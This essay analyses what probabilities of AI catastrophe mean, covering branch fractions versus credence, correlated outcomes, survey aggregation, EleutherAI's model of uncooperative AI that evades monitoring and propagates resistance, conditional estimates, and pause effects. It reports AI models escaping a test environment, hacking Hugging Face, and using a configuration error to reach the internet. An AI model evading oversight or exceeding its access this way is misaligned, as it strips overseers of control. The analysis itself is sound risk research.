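The LessWrong commenter who objected to confusing Everett branches with imagined possibilities gave the example of a ten-minute calculation whose correct answer is 63. The world branches constantly while the program runs, but if the program is sound, it returns 63 in every branch. If it has a bug and returns 62, it will probably return 62 in every branch, because the bug was there before the calculation began.

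The commenter conceded that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and that small differences in timing can affect a program that does several things at once. But engineers use memory that detects errors, and they harden computers for use in space. If differences between branches often changed the results of careful calculations, people would have noticed the unreliability. The commenter then asked how we know that whether humans survive AI isn't as fixed across branches as those results. A process already under way might reliably kill us or reliably save us, and we might assign probabilities only because we can't work out which.

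A "future Everett branch" is therefore not the same as a "possible future". Before you run the program, 62 and 63 are both possible futures for you, and you might reasonably give them even odds, but that doesn't mean half of the branches will contain each answer. Another participant in the thread made this mistake by claiming that a 99% chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1% of worlds. That would be true if 99% were the value of F. If it is somebody's credence, survivors may be in almost none of the branches or in nearly all of them.

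Another commenter accepted the distinction but objected that "in every branch" is a far stronger claim than "in most". The commenter imagined a calculation that fails only if 20 separate registers all go wrong, in a computer whose error correction means that corrupting each register takes ten physical flips. If a cosmic ray causes any given flip with a probability of 10⁻¹², all 200 flips happen together with a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. At 10²² operations per second, roughly the commenter's estimate of the world's computing power, people would wait about 10²³⁷⁰ years for one such failure. Yet some branches contain the failure. The Earth has many chaotic parts and no error correction of this kind, so humanity almost certainly survives in some branches too.

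The first commenter then made a weaker claim, that one outcome might occupy so large a fraction of branches that the others aren't worth any hope. This weaker claim is the one that matters for F. The other commenter agreed that uncertainty about how the world works is larger than quantum uncertainty about the outcome of advanced AI.

History may not resemble the program, because engineers design computers so that disturbances don't affect the answer, and nobody has designed politics or AI research that way. The comparison works best for the bug. If alignment is much harder than people can manage, a different election result or chief executive doesn't make it easier. If the difficulty is close to what people can manage, the comparison works less well, since F may then depend heavily on such accidents.

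### Why reruns fail together

Return to the person who gives even odds to F = 0.01 and F = 0.99. Their credence that any one rerun ends in catastrophe is 0.50. If two reruns were independent, the chance that both do would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the same constant applies to both reruns, so the chance is

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99² = 0.4901

In general, the chance that two reruns both fail is C² plus the variance of F across the values the constant might have. Here that is 0.25 + 0.2401. The correlation between the reruns is 0.96, and after seeing one rerun fail, this person should be 98% confident that the next one will too.

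The table gives the chance that at least one rerun avoids catastrophe. F is known to be 0.5 in the middle column and is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99 in the last column.

| Number of reruns | F is 0.5 | F is 0.01 or 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 51% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 82% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The actual world runs only once, but the difference between the columns still matters to anyone who wants to spread risk across several histories, as one proposal based on the many-worlds interpretation aimed to do.

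### Splitting the timeline

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, proposed using quantum measurements to make some important decisions. If many-worlds is correct, each option would then happen in some branches. He suggested that funders might use this method to decide whether to invest in an AI company, or that a public source of random numbers could switch to quantum ones and so influence many people's choices. A summer school had already chosen some of its students this way.

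Sempere knew that this would not increase the total weight of branches in which humanity survives. He hoped to increase the chance that humanity survives in at least one branch, for example from 50% to 75%. A commenter said they had no intuition that this chance mattered. One possible reply is Sempere's comparison with a family held hostage, where you might care a little about whether at least one relative survives, apart from how many do.

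The 75% holds only if the two branches are independent. If the risk comes mainly from an unknown constant, as in the example above, the figure is only 51%. Sempere wrote that randomising the colour of your house achieves nothing, since an AI that would kill everyone in one branch would also do so in the other. He recommended randomising decisions large enough to make the risks less correlated. But even a large decision does not change how difficult alignment is, so the correlation could stay high.

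A decision can lead to different outcomes in different branches if each option depends on a different unknown fact. One commenter imagined two fixed numbers, each a million bits long. A quantum coin decides which number matters, and humanity dies if that number is the product of exactly two primes. Whether each number is such a product is the same in every branch. If you independently gave each number a 50% chance of being one, the chance that at least one branch survives would be 75%.

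Another commenter described a case in which splitting does even better. Suppose you give even odds to two theories about investing in AI research. On one theory, investing has a 98% chance of leading to catastrophe and not investing is safe. On the other, the reverse is true. If you choose an option yourself, F is either 98% or 0, and your credence in catastrophe is 49%. If you let a quantum coin choose, half of the weight goes to each option, and F is 49% whichever theory is true. Your credence is still 49%, but uncertainty about a constant has become variation between branches. You can now be sure that a large share of branches survives and nearly as sure that a large share does not. The commenter doubted that this was an improvement, because anyone who values the existence of a good branch in itself should presumably regret the existence of a bad one.

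Sempere later added a note saying that he was less excited about the idea. One reason was that there are so many branches that deliberate splitting is astronomically unlikely to make the difference between no branch surviving and one surviving. He also noted that random molecular motion affects how stretches of DNA recombine when the body makes eggs and sperm, so branches come to contain different people even without deliberate splitting.

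He kept some of his original view in the discussion. He argued that there might be many branches, nearly all alike in the respect that matters, in which case the few survivors would have survived only through very strange coincidences, such as the first researchers to discover how to build a dangerous AI all dying of aneurysms. This is a good reason to doubt that survivors have much weight. The proposal still fails, because it aimed only at having some surviving branch, and a very strange one would count.

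### Averages that hide the extremes

In 2022 a health economist entered an essay contest on the probability of AI catastrophe, run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. His essay tried to estimate how likely different levels of risk are, as well as the average. It used a decision tree from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six things must all go wrong before catastrophe occurs. The economist asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step. He then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to estimate how common alien civilisations are. The method repeatedly draws a value for each step from the range of estimates and multiplies the values together.

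The result put 33.2% of the weight on worlds where the risk is below 1%, and 7.6% on worlds where it is above 35%. The geometric mean, which was the essay's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, was about 1.6%, compared with the Future Fund's central figure of 15%.

A smaller example shows why low values are so common. Suppose catastrophe needs three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, independently of the others.

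| Steps with probability 0.9 | Credence | F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.1% |

One low value makes the product small, so F has an even chance of being below 1%. The arithmetic mean is 12.5%, but the geometric mean, which comes from multiplying values and taking a root, is 2.7% because very low values reduce it much more.

The obvious objection is that betting odds follow the arithmetic mean. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if catastrophe happens, and someone would survive to collect. Under the beliefs in the table, the ticket has a 12.5% chance of winning, so it is worth 12.5 cents. Anyone who sold such tickets for 2.7 cents would lose an average of nearly 10 cents on each. The formula for C is also an arithmetic mean, for the same reason. It adds up the ways catastrophe could happen, weighting each by its probability.

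The essay's 1.6% is too low to be a credence, given its own weights. Even if every world in the top group had a risk of exactly 35%, that group would add 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the average. The middle group would add at least 0.592 × 1%, for a total of at least about 3.3%. The true average could be several times higher, depending on how risk is distributed within the groups.

The essay is more convincing when it describes the distribution. It claims that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, which is compatible with an average well above 3%. It also recommends spending more on finding out which kind of world we live in, which makes sense if most of the average comes from a few very dangerous possibilities. The whole sample gave roughly even odds that people could correct a misbehaving AI that had acquired substantial resources, while the experts gave a three in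 four chance that people would fail. This step explained almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall results.

The weight on low-risk worlds depends on whether the steps are independent. In the three-step example, suppose one underlying constant makes all the probabilities 0.9 or all of them 0.1, with even odds. F is then either 72.9% or 0.1%, and its average rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Real steps probably share causes in this way, because in a world where AI systems are hard to align, they may also be hard to correct. By the essay's own account, its results hold only under quite specific assumptions about structure. Its survey is also an imperfect guide to anyone's credence, since disagreement among 42 volunteers isn't the same as one careful person's uncertainty.

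### EleutherAI's model of control over AI

*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, observes that people in AI safety put the probability of AI takeover anywhere from under 1% to over 99%. In 2026, EleutherAI introduced a mathematical model that it hopes will turn such disagreements into disagreements about particular quantities. The model covers AI systems that help build the next generation of AI. It divides their work into a cooperative pool, which helps people find and fix bad behaviour, and an uncooperative pool, which resists oversight and tends to pass that resistance on to its successors.

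With some of the notation simplified, the central equations are

q′ = γ(U/P − q)

U = (1 − S)(a(1 − q) + bh + rq)

Here q is the uncooperative share of AI work and q′ is its rate of change. P is all the new AI work being produced and U is the uncooperative part of it, so q moves towards the share of new production that is uncooperative. The other quantities are:

- a and b, the rates of "leakage", at which cooperative AI systems and humans accidentally produce uncooperative AI;
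- h, the amount of human work relative to AI work, which shrinks as AI grows;
- r, how well uncooperative AI reproduces itself compared with cooperative AI;
- S, the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed;
- γ, how quickly new systems replace old ones.

S changes too. Humans and cooperative AI systems develop ways to detect misbehaviour, and developers fix detected misbehaviour at a steady rate. Uncooperative systems try to evade detection, and monitoring also gets harder as AI systems grow larger and more complicated. The model measures time by the growth of AI work, not in years, so it doesn't forecast how fast AI will advance.

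With EleutherAI's best guesses for all the parameters, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. The table lists single changes that would keep the share below 10%.

| Change | Size needed | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Less leakage from cooperative AI | About half the central estimate | Mainly if alignment turns out easier |
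| Weaker self-propagation by uncooperative AI | About 30% below that of cooperative AI | Mainly if the world turns out that way |
| Better monitoring | About three times as effective | A natural advantage, or more investment |
| Faster fixing of known problems | About six times the central rate | More investment |

Changes in the other direction can lead to complete takeover, and here leakage and self-propagation matter more than evasion. Changing the initial uncooperative share, the rate at which humans cause leakage, or humans' relative skill at monitoring doesn't bring the central path below 10%. The paths differ at first but converge on the same long-run result, because human work becomes a shrinking part of the total.

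To represent its uncertainty, EleutherAI drew many sets of parameters at random from plausible ranges and ran the model once for each set. The uncooperative share stayed low in 35% of these sampled worlds. The other 65% is a credence, an average over EleutherAI's uncertainty, rather than the fraction of reruns in which we lose control. The samples differ in quantities such as leakage and self-propagation, which the model holds constant throughout each run. The equations contain no chance events, so with the parameters and starting values fixed, every rerun of the model gives the same result, and F within the model is always 0 or 1. If the model were exactly right, two reruns of the real world would both go badly with a probability of 65%, rather than the 0.65² = 42% that independent outcomes would give.

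This doesn't show that F for the real world is near 0 or 1, because EleutherAI left out most of what could make reruns differ. Nobody in the model falls ill, wins an election or changes policy after a frightening incident. Several parameters, such as the speed of fixing, depend partly on what people decide to do. The model also keeps self-propagation constant, although EleutherAI expects it to change over time, and EleutherAI says some of the most important estimates are based only on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments. The assumption that all misbehaviour is self-propagating, which the calibration uses but EleutherAI says is not true today, makes a particularly large difference. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%.

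The samples also show how evidence can change a credence without changing the constants. EleutherAI considered the moment when AI contributes as much as humans do to building AI. The chance of a good outcome rose from 35% to 60% in samples where observed misbehaviour was then no higher than it is today, and fell to 29% in samples where it was higher. These figures are consistent with the averaging rule if about a fifth of the samples are in the first group (0.19 × 60 + 0.81 × 29 ≈ 35). By the time AI contributes five times as much as humans, the same test gives a wider gap, with a 79% chance of a good outcome in the first group and 22% in the second.

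The test can't make anyone certain of safety. For every good path EleutherAI sampled, there was a bad path whose rate of observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely. Uncooperative systems hide some of what they do, so a low observed rate might mean that there is little to find or that monitoring is poor. EleutherAI proposes keeping old models and retesting them with newer methods. If each new method reveals more misbehaviour in the same model, the original tests missed some. If the results level off, the later tests have probably found most of it. Retesting would help people estimate leakage and self-propagation, though only after a delay.

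## Conditioning on what happens after the start date

A speaker can specify where the reruns begin and also consider only those in which some later event occurs, such as a treaty in 2029. We fix the start by choosing which microstates belong in M before any history unfolds. Conditioning on a later event means letting every history unfold, discarding those without the event, and finding the share of the rest that end in catastrophe.

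In a deterministic world, Ana's ensemble contains a single history. If that history has no treaty, discarding it leaves no reruns, and the conditional fraction is undefined. In Ben's ensemble, discarding reruns also changes the mix of starting states. If cautious laboratory heads make a treaty more likely, they will be more common among the remaining reruns, even though the treaty comes years after the start.

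Let w be the share of reruns in which event A happens. The law of total probability, the same averaging rule that links a coarse description to finer ones, then gives

F = w × F(A) + (1 − w) × F(not A)

where F(A) is the fraction of catastrophes among reruns with the event and F(not A) is the fraction among the others. Suppose that companies build superintelligence with present methods in 5% of reruns, that humans go extinct in 95% of those, and that they go extinct in 1% of the rest. Then F is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.7%. A newspaper that quoted this person as expecting extinction with 95% probability would overstate their view almost seventeenfold.

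The last term cannot be negative, so w can be at most F/F(A). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% overall and 95% given some event must therefore think the event happens in at most about 10.5% of reruns. Calling the event likely would contradict those numbers.

### Published estimates and their conditions

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. The full thesis, which Lawfare quotes, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything remotely like the present understanding of AI. A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The thesis doesn't include an estimate of how often anyone will build one this way. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. A reader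 who fully accepted their thesis but thought a lasting ban 90% likely would put the chance of extinction at about 10%, if they saw no other way it could happen.

In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover, with 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from smarter systems that those systems build. Asked about a world that made no effort to avoid takeover, he raised the 15% to about 50%. He thought eventual takeover was 80–90% likely if that lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first. He warned readers to treat all his percentages as having half a significant figure, but the gap between 15% and 50% is too large to be explained by that imprecision.

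Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the debate about coin flips, show a similar pattern. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) puts the risk of takeover at 7% under the plan that needs the most political will, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Quoting only one of these figures, without the plan it assumes, could make him look like an optimist or a pessimist.

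A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares reached a much lower number by multiplying conditional probabilities. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training then fails to align them, and a 30% chance that better methods fail too. He added a 40% chance that no near miss prompts people to shut the systems down, and an 80% chance that the AI can then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. The table shows how his estimate changes as we assume that more of these steps have happened.

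| What we take for granted | Chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% |
| People build superintelligent agents | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training also fails to align them | 9.6% |
| Better methods also fail | 32% |
| No near miss leads to a shutdown either | 80% |

The critic's conditional figure of 80% is thus consistent with his overall figure of 2.6%. He gave roughly another 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. His inputs are doubtful, though, because the steps probably share causes, like those in the health economist's essay. He says that each probability assumes the other safeguards have failed, but he gives both methods the same 70% chance of success. Lowering the second method's chance to 40% would double the total to 5.2%. A shutdown may also only postpone the danger until somebody tries again, so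 the 60% he gives it would be easier to defend in an estimate with a near deadline.

### Conditions that contain the outcome

In the discussion of Christiano's figures, another participant put the chance of disaster at over 95% if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective. The participant then explained that this condition meant that whatever measures people try turn out to be insufficient, however large the risk proves to be, rather than that there is no policy. The estimate may therefore not conflict with Christiano's 50% as sharply as it appears to.

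If "insufficient" means "did not prevent a catastrophe", the figure is 100% by definition and therefore uninformative. The participant allowed for a small chance of escaping by luck, so the 95% is their estimate of how often catastrophe follows when precautions are inadequate. It does not measure how likely precautions are to be adequate, which is what most people want to know. The participant found that probability much harder to estimate, and said that changes in their overall view came entirely from it.

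"If no one solves alignment in time" has the same fault when "in time" means "before AI causes a catastrophe". One way to detect the fault is to ask whether an observer could tell that the condition holds before knowing the outcome. "No method has passed this list of tests by 2030" meets this standard. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition mostly meets it too, since people could inspect the techniques behind a new system before it did any harm. But "anything remotely like" is vague enough that, if a superintelligence turned out to be safe, a defender of the thesis could say that its makers must have understood AI much better than people do today.

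Conditions can also exclude the outcome. "If governments coordinate successfully" makes F zero when success means avoiding catastrophe.

### Pauses, rules and automated research in December 2026

Someone might now condition on events such as a lasting pause in frontier training, binding rules, or AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Companies have already done things that would satisfy a loosely worded version of each condition.

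OpenAI's September pause, for instance, has ended. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. It had stopped after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anyone who says "if there is a pause" should therefore say whether eleven days at one company would count.

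*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Other companies can carry on in the meantime, and Dario Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Reruns that start in December 2026 all begin with this delay under way, but they can differ in whether Anthropic ends it in January and whether other companies also delay.

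According to Lotz, American states have led on AI rules so far, while Washington argues about whether federal law should override them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the federal law that Amodei wants. Under it, regulators could block training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Amodei did not propose numerical thresholds, and he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both essays are proposals, so "if binding rules pass" still describes a future event, at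 least at federal level. Anyone using that condition would need to specify the rules, because a duty to report incidents and a power to stop training could have very different effects on F.

Research can be automated to different degrees. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* recounts Anthropic's October announcement that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed quantum circuits in a loop, using feedback from an automatic evaluator, with no human input between rounds. Amodei distinguishes this kind of help from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Conditioning on "automated AI research by 2030" could mean conditioning on this kind of help or on full recursive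 self-improvement, which would happen by then in far fewer reruns.

### Selecting a pause and imposing one

Even a precise condition can mislead, because the reruns that satisfy it may differ from the others in unstated ways. OpenAI's September pause followed a security failure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had also stopped some of its training earlier, after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pauses don't always have such a cause, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. But if we keep only the reruns with a long pause in 2028, we should expect unusually many of them to contain an AI disaster in 2027.

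Suppose an early disaster happens in 20% of reruns. It leads to a long pause 80% of the time, while only 10% of the other reruns have one. The disaster is also a sign of careless developers, so catastrophe is more common after it. Suppose also that a pause halves the risk of catastrophe, whether or not the disaster happened.

| | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| F after an early disaster | 30% | 60% |
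| F with no early disaster | 5% | 10% |
| F if we select reruns | 22% | 13% |
| F if we impose the choice on every rerun | 10% | 20% |

Selecting reruns by whether they contain a pause makes the pause look harmful. Two thirds of the reruns with a pause had the early disaster, compared with about one in twenty of those without one. To learn what a pause does, we have to compare what happens when every rerun is given a pause, including those where nobody was frightened into it, with what happens when none is.

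Let z stand for the earlier circumstances that affect both the pause and the catastrophe. Selecting and imposing then average the same fractions with different weights:

F(selected) = Σ P(z | A) × F(A, z)

F(imposed) = Σ P(z) × F(A, z)

The first formula uses the circumstances that usually accompany the event, and the second uses the circumstances of the whole ensemble. Statisticians write the imposed version as P(outcome | do(A)), in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. The two formulas agree if the event happens equally often in all circumstances, as it would if a quantum coin decided it.

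*My AI Opinions* contains both kinds of estimate. It gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, but only a 15% chance that talks would produce one if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause. For the second figure, the author imagines the Trump administration's attitude "magically changing" and deliberately excludes futures in which many frightening AI disasters really do change it. Those futures and possible changes of government help explain why the first figure is higher.

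The author then asks whether a 40% chance of a pause should lower his 20% p(doom) to about 12%. That would follow if a pause removed all the risk and the risk without one stayed at 20% (0.6 × 20% = 12%). He rejects this, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and partly because he expects pauses to be more common in futures that are safer anyway, for instance because AI arrives later. He puts the risk without a pause a few points above 20% and the overall risk a few points below. If we read those as 22% and 18%, the risk given a pause is 12% (0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 12% = 18%). The ten-point gap would overstate how much a pause reduces the risk, because part of it exists only because pauses are more common in safer futures, so selection can make a pause look better than it is as well as worse.

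Learning of a pause could also change someone's credence about an unknown constant, such as how hard advanced AI is to build, without changing what happens in any rerun.

The distinction also affects how far apart the critic and Yudkowsky and Soares are. Their condition rules out reruns in which a new alignment method arrives and, if we count a shutdown as preventing superintelligence, reruns with a shutdown. On the critic's numbers, among reruns where people would build superintelligence unless a near miss stopped them, ordinary training is enough in 70%, new methods solve the problem in 21%, and a shutdown does in 5.4%. In the other 3.6%, people go ahead with a misaligned system, which succeeds four times in five. Selecting the reruns that meet the condition gives 2.88/73.6, or 3.9%. Imposing the condition on all of them, so that nobody finds a new method or shuts anything down, gives 0.3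 × 0.8 = 24%. Selecting gives a lower figure because it discards most of the dangerous reruns, those in which people dealt with the danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares mean that going ahead with present methods would be fatal, 24% is the fairer number to compare with their near-certainty. The disagreement is still large, but smaller than it would be with 2.6%.

An imposed event needs its own description because the history before it did not lead to it. Christiano conceded that "no effort" to avoid takeover was not a fully coherent counterfactual, and that it was hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation. He did specify, for example, that AI developers could still sell their systems to police forces and armies, but that governments would not pass a set of new laws against AI. Since he was imagining a change to the world, the limit on w from the law of total probability doesn't apply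 to his 50%. He could hold that estimate even if he thought a world with no effort would never come about.

The description of a pause has to include its length and what else happens during it. *My AI Opinions* guesses that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. Such a pause would reduce AI catastrophes partly because other catastrophes would sometimes happen first. The benefit would be smaller if the outcome being measured were human extinction from any cause.

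### Conditions on the forecaster's own choices

Suppose the head of an AI company puts F at 20%, assuming that the company starts training its next model in January. Waiting until July would lower F to 14%. The 20% may be accurate, but it takes the January start as given, even though the head of the company controls the date and could lower F by six percentage points by waiting. A journalist with no influence over the company might prefer the overall figure, which averages over what the company may do. The head of the company needs both conditional figures, calculated by imposing each start date on the reruns. If the company usually delays only when a model has done badly in tests, the reruns in which it chooses to delay could end in catastrophe more often than the others, even though delaying helps.

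In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to thinking of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. This is a good objection to a developer who treats an overall F as a reason to do nothing, but not to F itself, because the reruns include people making those choices. Amodei also calls a pause infeasible, which concerns how many reruns contain one, and undesirable, which concerns what would happen if someone imposed it.

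Amodei's claim that people can make the risks very small "with the right choices" is also conditional. If the right choices are whichever ones lead to safety, the condition already includes the outcome. He names some of them, including careful training, better ways of looking inside models, and a willingness to hold a model back. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good practice and moderate caution would be enough. The complaint seems fair, because how much good practice can achieve depends on how hard alignment is.

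## One invented model under different specifications

The effect of each choice is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. The model below and its quantities are invented. Its percentages show only how much F, the fraction of reruns that end in catastrophe, depends on the specification, and are not evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Let R be safety readiness, meaning how well people could control a very powerful AI system if one appeared. R is 0 in December 2026. Each year it changes by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A breakthrough in testing might raise R more than usual, and the loss of an experienced team might lower it. After four years, a company builds a system able to take over. If R is then below D, the difficulty of alignment, the system takes over, which counts as the catastrophe.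 The deadline for the catastrophe is 2050.

After four years of average gains, the mean of R is 4. Each shock has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent shocks add, so R has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

### Three values of D

F is the probability that R ends up below D. Suppose that D is 0. The first step is to express the gap between D and the mean of R in standard deviations:

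z = (0 − 4)/2 = −2

*Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, from the American standards institute NIST, lists the area under the standard normal curve between 0 and 2 as 0.47725. Half of the area lies above 0, so the area above 2 is 0.5 − 0.47725 = 0.02275. The curve is symmetrical, so the area below −2 is the same, and F is 2.3%.

If D is 8, z is +2 and F is 0.5 + 0.47725 = 97.7%. If D is 4, D equals the mean of R, so F is 50%. Luck varies by the same amount whether D is 0, 4 or 8. But a catastrophe requires very bad luck when D is 0, and avoiding one requires equally good luck when D is 8.

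Suppose someone doesn't know D and gives equal credence to 0, 4 and 8. Their credence in catastrophe is (2.3% + 50% + 97.7%)/3 = 50%. This is an average of three possible rerun fractions, not itself a rerun fraction. They give two-thirds credence to F being close to 0 or 1. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, would call the three fractions "frequencies" and the 50% a "probability".

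Kaplan and Garrick explain what a probability means with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who is 50% confident of catastrophe is as confident of it as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 500 or lower while blindfolded. This comparison doesn't require rerunning history.

Another person might be certain that D is 4 and also report 50%. If researchers then discovered that D is 8, the first person's credence would rise to 97.7%, and the second person would have to admit a mistake.

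From here on, D is 4 unless stated otherwise.

### How much the exact state settles

Suppose that every rerun starts from the exact physical state of December 2026 and that the laws are deterministic. The yearly shocks then only look random, because the starting state determines all four. R has only one possible value in 2030, so F is 0 or 1. Half of the exact states compatible with an R of 0 lead to catastrophe.

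Learning that the shocks are deterministic shouldn't change anybody's bets, so someone who was 50% confident of catastrophe can remain so. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies chapter on earthquake hazard, illustrates why with a coin toss. A rational person would accept the same odds just before the toss and just after it, as long as nobody has revealed the result.

If the laws involve chance, the exact state might settle part of the outcome. Suppose three of the four units of variance come from facts already settled, such as undiscovered flaws in current models, and one comes from later chance. R in 2030 is then 4, plus the settled part, plus random shocks with a standard deviation of 1. If the settled part is +2, R averages 6, z is (4 − 6)/1 = −2, and F is 2.3%. If the settled part is −2, R averages 2 and F is 97.7%.

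Both of those starting states are fairly unusual. The settled part has a standard deviation of √3 (about 1.73), so it exceeds +2 in 12% of starting states and falls below −2 in another 12%. In the other three quarters, F is between 2.3% and 97.7%. For the outcome to be "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other, as Nate Soares guesses, the exact state would have to settle much more. If it settled 3.99 of the four units, F would be under 1% or over 99% in about 91% of starting states. With three units settled, F is that extreme in only 18% of them.

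Starting the reruns in December 2029, when only one year of shocks remains, gives similar results. If R has reached 5, it will average 6 a year later, with a standard deviation of 1, and F is 2.3%. If R has reached 3, F is 50%, and if it has reached only 1, F is 97.7%.

The percentages match because three years of shocks have the same variance as the settled part had, but the good or bad luck arises at different times. A thorough enough investigation in 2026 could in principle find an existing flaw that will reduce R, but it could not foresee chance events in 2028 that will reduce R.

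### Vaguer and earlier starts

All the reruns so far began with R at an exact value, either 0 in 2026 or a single value in 2029. A newspaper reader could not tell an R of 0 from one that was somewhat higher or lower, so reruns from a newspaper description should start with a range of values. Here the starting values follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Their variance of 2.25 adds to the variance of 4 from the shocks. R in 2030 still averages 4, but its standard deviation is now √6.25 = 2.5.

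When D is 0, z is (0 − 4)/2.5 = −1.6, and F rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. When D is 8, F falls from 97.7% to 94.5%, and when D is 4, F stays at 50%.

The vaguer start raises F when alignment is easy because bad starting points increase the chance of catastrophe more than good ones reduce it. With D at 0, a rerun that starts from an R of 0 has a 2.3% chance of catastrophe. Starting from −3 raises that to 31%, while starting from +3 can only lower it to almost zero. When D is 4, the effects of good and bad starting points cancel out exactly.

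The vaguer start also requires a measure over the starting values. Centring it on 0 is a choice, and someone might think that badly prepared worlds make up more of the starting values consistent with the newspapers. If the measure were centred on −1 and D kept at 4, F would be 66%.

Suppose the start is moved back to 1950, 40% of reruns produce a system able to take over by 2050, and R is below D in half of those when the system arrives. F is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. As with a start in 1900, the deadline lowers F, and F could not exceed 40% however hard alignment was.

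### Delays and safety progress

Suppose somebody imposes a four-year delay on every rerun, so the system arrives after eight years. R then has a mean of 8, a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.83. With D at 4, z is (4 − 8)/2.83 = −1.41, and F falls from 50% to 7.9%. The delay lowers F so much because it doubles the mean of R while increasing the standard deviation by only about 40%.

If D is 8, the same delay lowers F from 97.7% to 50%. For the person with equal credence in 0, 4 and 8, it lowers the credence in catastrophe from 50% to 19%.

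Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a longer delay. A group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposes spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Nine extra years in the invented model would reduce F to 0.6%, or to 8.3% if D were 8.

These benefits depend on readiness continuing to grow. If R gains nothing on average, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 after four years. With D at 4, z is +2 and F is 97.7%. Imposing the four-year delay lowers F only to 92%, because R can then reach D only through lucky shocks.

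Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds something similar with a model in which the risk at launch declines as safety work advances. Waiting achieves little when that work advances very slowly. But he is looking for the launch date that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive, many of whom would die of other causes during a long wait, which is a different question. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In the invented model, F would rise from 50% to 76% if safety teams broke up during the four extra years and R fell by half a unit a year.

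The effect of a pause also depends heavily on how AI companies use their computers during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. In the paper's numerical scenario, the laboratory learns about safety half as fast during a pause if all the computing power goes to customers, and 2.16 times as fast if the freed computing power goes to safety research. If R grew at those rates during the four extra years, F would be 24% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Gan stresses that the scenario's numbers are not estimates, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to ask anyone who predicts the effect of a pause what they expect to happen during it.

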